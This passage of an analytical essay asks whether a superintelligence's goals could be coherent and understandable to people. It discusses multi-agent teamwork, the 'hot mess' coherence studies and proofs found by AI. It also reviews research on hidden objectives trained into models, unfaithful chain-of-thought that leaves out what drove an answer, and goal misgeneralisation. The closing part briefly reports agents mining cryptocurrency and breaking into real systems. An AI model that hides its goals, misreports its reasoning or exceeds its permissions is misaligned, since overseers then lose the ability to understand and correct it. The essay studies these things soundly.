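Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This could mean that better models will gain less from teamwork. But the computing budget was fixed, so every message between agents left less for the task itself. OpenAI had no such limit, and a superintelligence wouldn't either if it could get more computers. Kim and colleagues therefore show that dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents is often wasteful, not that 10,000 agents achieve no more than one.

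Zhou and colleagues tested the overhead of teamwork in programming contests where generating text, running tests and taking time all drew on a fixed budget. A team that used as many parallel workers as possible scored 3 points, largely because it spent its budget on messages. A cautious team that worked in sequence scored 8 but took 300 minutes. A third team, which adjusted the number of workers to its remaining budget, also scored 8 in a fraction of the time. The record of how the first team spent its budget is more convincing than the scores, which are weak evidence on their own because a single GPT-5-Codex agent scored anywhere from 3 to 29 in the main contests.

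A coordinator can catch mistakes before they spread, but it can also become a bottleneck if it has to read every report itself. If it spends one minute on a report from each of 10,000 agents, a single round of reports takes almost a week. A hundred managers could cut this to a little over three hours if each read the reports of a hundred agents, all working at the same time, and the coordinator then read the managers' hundred summaries. But the coordinator would see only what the managers thought worth passing on.

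An aim that spans several domains would probably resemble the finance tasks much of the time, since lawyers and chemists can work separately for weeks. It would resemble Minecraft whenever a decision in one domain changed what was possible in the others. A system with good judgement could use a large team for the first kind of work and a single agent for the second. Kim and colleagues found that the best structure can partly be predicted. Their statistical model identified it in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but was much worse at predicting the actual scores.

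### Whether the aim would hold together

Many arguments about AI takeover assume that a superintelligence would pursue its goal very consistently, which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls being "supercoherent". He doubts this because humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" of changing and self-defeating objectives. In a survey he ran, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. However, the survey measured people's impressions, and a clever creature may look incoherent only because it has more goals.

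Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, looked for the same pattern in models' mistakes. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence", the paper's term, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Three invented systems illustrate this measure when the right answer is 10.

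| System | Two attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 9.9 and 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

System A is consistently wrong, as a machine with the wrong goal might be. System B is wrong in a different way each time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions taking longer doesn't seem to fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

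The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or slightly more so on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their aim at the right point improved more than their reliability in moving towards it. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may fail more like an industrial accident than like a determined pursuit of the wrong goal, unless developers have trained it on a badly chosen goal.

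RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. System C, for example, is almost always right and would be very good at pursuing an aim, yet it scores the same as System B. RobertM also complained that most of the experiments on size showed errors becoming more consistent or staying equally consistent, and that none of the experiments supports conclusions about superintelligence.

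A member of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused people, and the team now calls the link with model intelligence "inconsistent" in its revised summary. Another member defended the main point, arguing that if a model sometimes pursues a goal nobody trained it to pursue, it matters whether the goal is the same in every copy and from one day to the next. That is a good reason to care about variance, and it bears on whether thousands of copies would serve one aim. But the experiments measured mistakes on tasks with known right answers, so they can't show whether a model's untrained goals vary in the same way.

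Two critiques offer other explanations for the finding about longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but predicts that most of the inconsistency comes from models losing track of information they read much earlier. If so, repeating the goal just before a decision should fix many of the errors. Nobody seems to have tried this on the hot mess paper's data, but a large team could easily include agents whose only job was to remind the others of the goal.

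Running many copies of a system could also make it more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from one of OpenAI's models and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Suppose a system has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, so that 90% of its error comes from inconsistency. Averaging 100 independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.09, and inconsistency then accounts for only about 8% of the remaining error. The team warns that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which usually can't be undone and retried. Copies could still vote on a plan before anyone acts on it. Voting would make the system pursue its aim more reliably, even if its developers never wanted that aim.

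Other research gives a more mixed picture of how consistent the goals themselves are. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites findings that larger models have more consistent preferences, and that reasoning reduces the inconsistencies that remain. It also cites evidence that the character a model presents tends to drift over long conversations and tasks. A reply to Sohl-Dickstein's original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argues that developers select for coherence whenever they train models to be useful, since an agent that keeps forgetting its purpose won't sell. Agents can already keep to a simple aim for a long time. The best models ran a simulated vending machine steadily for a year, and Claude models kept trying to complete their hacking exercises for many hours, even when they should have stopped.

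Those aims were narrow, and one agent could usually see the whole record of the task. Copies working in different domains would each see only part of the situation, and might disagree about what the aim required. If they were told to improve public health, the copies in a hospital might spend money on treatment that the copies in charge of finance were trying to save for vaccines. Large companies have the same problem with their departments, and many still make money. One reader of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable now. Similarly, a superintelligence whose copies often worked against each other could lose much of its efficiency and still pursue its aim in more domains than any company does.

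## Whether an objective could be beyond human understanding

Someone might see a superintelligence's factories, contracts and experiments across several domains and have no idea what they were for. Alfonseca and colleagues say that its objectives might be incomprehensible, but the best-known impossibility arguments are about predicting a machine's actions or following its reasoning, not about understanding its objectives.

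### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers can't work out what would happen once there were minds greater than their own.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain the difficulty of predicting a smarter system. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it does by making those moves. Programmers therefore cannot predict every move of a machine that plays better than they do. In *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people likewise cannot predict every action of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its final goals.

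Building on Vinge's point, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can still predict that the system will succeed. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer can do no better than give each a 5% chance. The observer would make the same forecast for a machine that picks among the 20 moves at random, but would expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. If the random player makes a strange move, its opponent expects to beat it sooner, whereas Deep Blue's opponent should suspect a good reason for such a move.

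People can work out perfect play in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, so a cleverer machine can't play it better. Surprising behaviour doesn't prove superior ability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than people overall but surprises them by considering options they find hard to search.

Even if people were confident that a superintelligence would achieve its goal, they could predict almost nothing about the resulting world without knowing what the goal was. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that they could still learn something. If they found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it moved electricity efficiently and that somebody capable had built it for a purpose, even if they never discovered the purpose.

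A machine's unpredictable actions are poor evidence that its goal is incomprehensible, because even a machine with a goal as simple as winning at chess will act unpredictably.

### What the undecidability theorem leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no general procedure can sort all harmful programs from harmless ones. They take an arbitrary program and add an instruction to harm people once it finishes. A perfect harm-checker would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed no general procedure can do.

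The theorem only rules out a method that works for *every* program. Someone can still prove that a particular program, such as one that prints the date and stops, is harmless. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* makes this point about Rice's theorem, a more general result of the same kind. It adds that a procedure can decide some traits for all programs, such as how many internal states a machine has. Harm isn't one of these traits, because it depends on what a program does rather than how it is built.

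The theorem also does not show whether people can understand a program's goal. Imagine a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and releases a poison if it finds one. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in the 1990s, nobody could have shown that the program was safe. His proof showed that it was, but anyone could already understand the program's goal.

### Explanations too long to follow

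*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that a superintelligence would make some decisions that no human could completely understand, even with a perfectly accurate explanation. The paper's simplest example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. Listing all hundred facts and every connection strength in the network would be accurate but useless to the applicant.

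People understand one another's goals well enough to trade, marry and go to war, yet they don't meet this very high standard either. Yampolskiy notes that most people can't explain how they recognise a face, and that in experiments, split-brain patients made up reasons for what they had already done.

Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are 2<sup>*N*</sup> strings of *N* binary digits but only 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shortened version of a decision, some possible decisions have no explanation. But the strings that can't be shortened are those without a pattern, and the actions of an agent pursuing a goal have a pattern. The short description "It does whatever makes the most paperclips", together with facts about the world, accounts for an enormous number of actions.

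Yampolskiy also argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent set of rules that a computer could apply will prove every truth about whole numbers. He matches decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. Another problem is that a machine can't have reached a decision through a proof that doesn't exist. An explanation would describe whatever did lead to the decision.

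Yampolskiy's argument from human limits is better. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. A person checking one step a second would need about 32,000 years to check an argument with a trillion essential steps. Yampolskiy also predicts that people couldn't understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. This is less convincing, because IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is.

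Reasoning that no person could follow, if it exists, might still serve a simple goal. Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation is a chess program that sacrifices its queen because this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A beginner might get lost at the third move and still understand that the program gave up its queen to force checkmate.

Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to its listeners. It could then hide its goal from everyone, but people might still be able to understand that goal if the AI described it honestly in one sentence.

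### Goals that require a missing concept

In the 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

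His idea applies easily to AI, though he was not writing about it. If a machine could form a concept that humans can't, it might try to get more of whatever the concept refers to.

McGinn also imagines a mind that runs into such a limit. Its ideas can only be copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. It could never think about atoms, but it might notice that the physical world needed explaining and be permanently puzzled. People watching a machine with an incomprehensible goal might similarly sense that its projects had something in common, but never be able to say what.

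People might also think they understood the goal when they didn't. McGinn's *Interrogative Closure* discusses questions that people can't properly formulate, and compares them to a child asking why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. The child doesn't realise the question is confused. Similarly, people might decide that a machine wanted "order", find that this predicted most of its behaviour, and then be badly surprised.

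McGinn points out that it is hard to give an example of a question people can't grasp, since giving one would require grasping it. The same is true of goals people can't grasp. The lack of examples is therefore no evidence against such goals, but it leaves people who think they are possible with little support beyond the comparison with animals.

That comparison may exaggerate human limits. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a reply to McGinn, argues that he confuses two kinds of understanding. People may be able to represent the right answer to a question without grasping it psychologically. For example, nobody can picture a ball in a hundred dimensions, but mathematicians can define one in a single line and calculate its volume. If a machine's goal were to pack such balls as tightly as possible, people could state that goal and check the machine's progress.

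Unlike monkeys, humans can use algebra, telescopes and computers to represent things they can't imagine. A goal would be fully incomprehensible only if people couldn't understand it even with these tools. This doesn't rule out such a goal, but it does mean that a goal isn't incomprehensible just because people can't imagine it.

### Deutsch's argument from computers

The physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that no thought is permanently out of human reach. He starts from the premise that all thinking is computation. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, and that technology can make up any difference in speed or memory.

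In an interview Patel published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch discusses a suggestion he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that extraterrestrials might have brains adapted to concepts humans can't have. He replies that any such special hardware could only be another computer, and that engineers could in principle build a device that did the same job and connect it to a human brain.

The weak point is the step from computing something to understanding it. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably calculate a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function. He would only be following rules, and would not understand the result in any useful sense. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand could likewise carry out every step that led it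 to buy a piece of land and still not know what the land was for.

Deutsch also replies that people are universal *explainers*, able to understand anything that has an explanation. But this is much harder to establish than the fact about computers. As another contributor observes, if there were something humans couldn't think of, they couldn't discover that limit by thinking of it.

More than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, meaning they can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that in principle they could, apart from people with brain defects, and blamed culture and motivation for the differences between people. He compared the low scorers to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. This explanation is difficult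 to test, because one can attribute almost any failure to learn to a lack of motivation.

Deutsch's answer also depends on who counts as human. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion accepts that a gradually enhanced version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to him as he is now. A superintelligence built in the next few years would mostly deal with people with ordinary brains. Its goal could be incomprehensible to all of them even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually become able to understand.

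He also thinks a true general intelligence would create its own objectives and keep revising them, as people do. Its choices would be hard to predict without running the program, and nobody could prove in advance that it would never have a particular idea. People might therefore understand the machine's current goals without knowing what its later goals would be.

### Davidson's argument from interpretation

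Deutsch argues that people could understand any goal. The philosopher Donald Davidson's work suggests a different objection, that if people could not interpret a machine at all, they would have no grounds for saying it had a goal.

Writing about languages, Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that people could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own. His reason is that nobody can work out what speakers mean without assuming a good deal about what they believe, and the only possible starting point is that they are right about most things. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a slightly different kind of boat. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently, and a listener can decide only by assuming that most of the friend's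 other beliefs are sensible.

He considers an obvious way around this, in which humans could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but humans couldn't translate Plutonian. Humans would still have to know that the Saturnians were *translating* Plutonian, and if the Saturnians appeared to say so, humans might wonder whether their own translation of Saturnian was correct.

The argument also applies to machines. A hurricane moves huge quantities of matter, but nobody thinks it has an incomprehensible objective. People would regard a machine as an agent because they could make sense of some of what it did. They might explain a purchase of copper, for instance, by saying that the machine wanted cable and believed that copper conducts electricity.

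Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this tradition to AI. He accepts that a machine's psychology may be very unlike a human's, but he expects that, at the least, a system that wants something will do what it believes will achieve it. This is plausibly part of what wanting and believing are. He also expects people to develop new categories where "belief" and "desire" fit badly.

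Davidson's argument works against a machine that is incomprehensible in every respect, but a machine could have an incomprehensible final goal and still be understandable in other ways. He allows that translation can fail in places, as long as enough of it succeeds to make the failures intelligible. People might understand what a machine believed about copper, prices and contract law, and why it wanted cable, but not its final goal. They would still have good evidence that it had one, because its purchases and projects would fit together like the parts of the alien machine. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) goes further and uses Davidson's work to construct counterexamples to his claim that there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

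In practice, a machine's behaviour may fit too many interpretations. A machine that buys all the copper on the market might be planning to make cable or to keep copper from a rival. Looking inside the machine could help people tell which interpretation is right. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour, whereas the philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person. Engineers can get far more of these facts about a computer than about a brain.

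But they need to find more than which concepts are active. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either thought could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. An engineer who couldn't tell which would not know the system's goal, but would have no trouble understanding it once somebody explained it.

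### Alien goals and dangerous goals

People can state a paperclip maximiser's goal, measure its progress by counting paperclips and predict that it will need metal, even though they can't see why anyone would care so much about paperclips. MIRI's argument that training will produce odd goals is therefore a reason to expect alien goals, but people may still be able to understand them.

A trained goal might also consist of thousands of preferences and exceptions, too many for anyone to keep in mind. It would be hard to state in full, but people could still understand it roughly, just as they often choose good presents for a close friend without being able to list everything the friend likes.

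How dangerous a goal is depends on what a powerful system would do to achieve it, and much less on whether people understand it.

| Goal | Can people state it? | Can most people see the point? | Danger from a very powerful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | Yes | Yes | High, if it seizes computers and stops people switching it off |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes | No | High, because it could use almost anything as material |
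| Switch itself off at once | Yes | Perhaps not | Very low |
| Something that requires a concept humans lack | No | No | Unknown without some idea of what it would use or destroy |

Alfonseca and colleagues give maximising happiness as an example of a disastrous objective. Most people would understand that objective and many would approve of it, so the danger would remain even if incomprehensible goals turned out to be impossible.

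Understanding a goal would still help people respond to it. Developers could check whether it was the goal they had intended. People could look for a compromise, such as offering metal from asteroids to a paperclip maximiser if it left the Earth alone. If they couldn't understand a machine's goal, they would have little idea what to offer it beyond electricity or computer chips, or when it would gain by breaking an agreement.

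## How well people follow systems that already outperform them

To bargain with a superintelligence or correct its goal, people would have to follow a system more capable than they are. They already try to do this in a few fields. Chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades, and AI now proves theorems that mathematicians could not. The evidence from chess is mostly about how well people predict a machine's actions, while in mathematics it is about how well they follow its reasoning. Researchers have also tested whether people can identify a system's goal without being told it, but only with language models.

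### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that the program uses and people don't, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

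AlphaZero searches through possible moves with the help of a neural network, which turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a *v* that satisfied

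*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line)

at every step. Among the lists that did, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was avoiding, such as the loss of a piece.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move less than 20% of the time, trained it on examples of a concept and tested it on new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games captured them about as well as AlphaZero's games did, which left about 18 of every thousand original concepts.

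Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried about four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, which came with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried about four new puzzles per concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
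| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably still too large to be luck alone.

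It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers did run such a comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The experiment with the grandmasters also can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that another program had learned easily.

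In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and comes out better. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

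The scores count how often the players chose AlphaZero's move, so they measure how well the players predicted its actions. The players' comments suggest that they also followed some of its reasoning once they had seen it. A grandmaster apparently learned to use the concept, but it has no name and nobody could put it fully into words. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for the concept have in common.

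### Checking a proof and understanding it

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that his supervisor asked him to read a difficult handwritten proof in the autumn of 1985. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind them. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

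To check a proof, a mathematician confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. A mathematician who also understands why the steps lead to the result can usually explain the proof briefly or adapt it to another problem. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. People then need to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it means what they think it means, but they don't need to check the steps themselves.

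In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying them all takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes roughly

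2<sup>*K* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)</sup>

steps, where *K* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.75 when *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> and still about 0.31 when *n* is 2<sup>1024</sup>.

OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October, with a version in Lean. Two days later, Fortnow recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell and linked to another by Shiva Kintali. Both simplified the argument by not seeking the fastest possible method. Fortnow thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", though he hadn't verified OpenAI's proof himself.

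A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. They say, in an account quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), that the main ideas were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions. AI therefore helped people understand a result that AI had found, so unaided human reading speed is a poor guide to what people can eventually follow.

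Experts often trust a machine's proof before they understand it. Another of OpenAI's results settled a problem that Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, had partly solved in 2016. The proof started from Yuen's own paper and used further techniques to overcome the limits of the earlier approach. Yuen presumed it was correct because it apparently had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to *know* that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

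Most people, including mathematicians, already rely on authority for most of the mathematics they use. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous human proofs, even after hearing their inventors explain them. Checking proofs in Lean makes this kind of trust safer. About 45% of the mathematical papers that OpenAI released in early October came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

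The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on 20 November as millions of lines of Lean code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two organisations, including the one behind Lean, confirmed the next day that it was correct. Alpöge released no paper to explain it. He said a written version would run to 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

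In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, so they would not call Alpöge's Lean code a proof. Their account of what mathematicians want from proofs is reasonable, but the Riemann hypothesis is now known to be true whatever anyone calls the code, although people still lack an explanation of *why* it is true.

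This is also weak evidence that the reasoning is beyond human understanding. By early December, mathematicians had had the code for only about two weeks. Alpöge said he had made the proof long partly because he found big numbers funny, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Nobody had tried very hard to make it readable, whereas O'Donnell, Kintali, Mazor and Pass had all set out to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A better test will be whether mathematicians can explain the Riemann proof after several years of work, with help from AI.

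### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Chalmers compares this to a person thinking out loud. Because the steps are already in sentences, researchers can avoid some of the work of decoding the network's internal numbers. But the sentences may be "unfaithful", meaning they misdescribe what produced the answer.

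Researchers can test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

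Models acknowledged other hints less often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, including one hidden in the question's formatting data. On average, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Faithfulness is therefore not a fixed property of a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier research, which found that faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning.

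*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints. It gave them a question, such as whether one city lies south of another, and separately gave them the same question with the cities swapped. A model that answers yes both times must have given reasons for at least one wrong answer. If it does this systematically, something other than its stated reasons probably explains the answers. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern on 13% of question pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%. These rates are not comparable with the hint results, because a model can answer consistently and still leave out its real reasons.

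Researchers have also tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, as *Lie to Me* describes. If the answer stays the same whatever the edit, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models usually write a long draft before the answer that users see. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the drafts may be more faithful than the visible answers, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how much the two differ in models that anyone can download. Even a draft with nothing false in it can be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important influence.

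These tests all concern reasoning, mostly about short questions. A model can follow a professor's hint without working anything out, so it need not mention the hint in writing. Planning a company or a laboratory takes many steps, and a system that relied on written notes to track them would be less able to leave its purpose out of those notes. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about long projects than the hint tests suggest. That advantage would disappear if a system could do the same planning without writing anything down.

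### Finding a goal that somebody hid

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a goal into a language model and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on documents about invented flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited flaws that the second stage had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of specific behaviors.

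Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three found the goal. Between them, they examined the model's internal representations, searched its training data and tested its behaviour with unusual questions. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the goal.

This is much closer to the problem of an unknown goal than anything in chess or mathematics. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The successful teams could also find written clues, because the training documents described the relevant flaws in plain English. A goal that developed by accident might leave no such documents.

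The model was also not a superintelligence, and people had invented its goal. The experiment shows that researchers can sometimes identify a goal they haven't been told about if they already have the concepts to describe it. It can't show whether they would recognise a goal that humans lack the concepts to describe, because people could not have invented such a goal.

### How much it helps to know the goal already

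Grandmasters know that AlphaZero is trying to win, so they can judge a strange bishop move by asking how it helps to achieve that. Mathematicians have known what the Riemann hypothesis says since 1859, so even if a proof ran to 60,000 pages, they could ask how each part helps prove it.

Suppose someone watched a machine play a version of chess in which the first player to lose every piece wins, but thought the game was ordinary chess. The machine's best moves would look like terrible blunders, and studying more of them would not help much until the observer noticed which player won. People watching a company buy land, chips and electricity have no such result to learn from, at least until its projects are finished.

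Even a very simple goal can be hard to infer from behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe an agent in a small simulated world that was supposed to collect apples and avoid monsters. It also collected shields, which protected it from attack. This looked sensible until researchers put the agent in a world without monsters, where it kept collecting shields. Collecting them had apparently become a goal in itself, as collecting keys had for the agent that ignored the chests.

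People could identify the mistake because they could remove the monsters. It would be harder to tell whether a superintelligence wanted money for its own sake or as a means to something else, because money is useful almost everywhere it might operate. Researchers could build a simulation in which money was useless, but the system might recognise the test.

Schut and colleagues' method could help here, because its first stage does not require knowing the system's final goal. That stage looks for what distinguishes the plans a system prefers from those it rejects. They suggest that similar methods might work on systems other than AlphaZero, though they haven't tried it. Researchers would still have to interpret the resulting numbers. Schut and colleagues could not fully describe what they had found in chess, even with a known goal and world champions to help.

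### Whether human text keeps an AI's goals readable

One reason to expect that people could understand an AI's goals is that language models learn from human writing. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made an argument of this kind in 2023 about "language agents". Such an agent has a language model and one or more files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. The surrounding program gives the relevant sentences to the model, which uses them to plan what to do next. The program then records what the agent observes as further sentences.

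The main example is Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the agent's experiences to a stream of memories and gives the important ones to the language model, which plans the agent's next day. A person can find out what an agent wants by reading its file.

Carlsmith's estimates imply that if people develop artificial general intelligence, there is about a 10% chance that they will lose control of AI and suffer an existential catastrophe as a result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the rise of language agents should reduce that figure by roughly a factor of ten.

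Their argument depends on the written sentences controlling what the agent does. The hint tests show that something can influence a model without appearing in its explanation, and the same could be true of a goal. Nothing in ROME's assigned tasks indicated that it would mine cryptocurrency. Claude Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task when it broke into real systems, but a reader could not have learned from its instructions how recklessly it would do so. A readable goal is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of what an agent will do.

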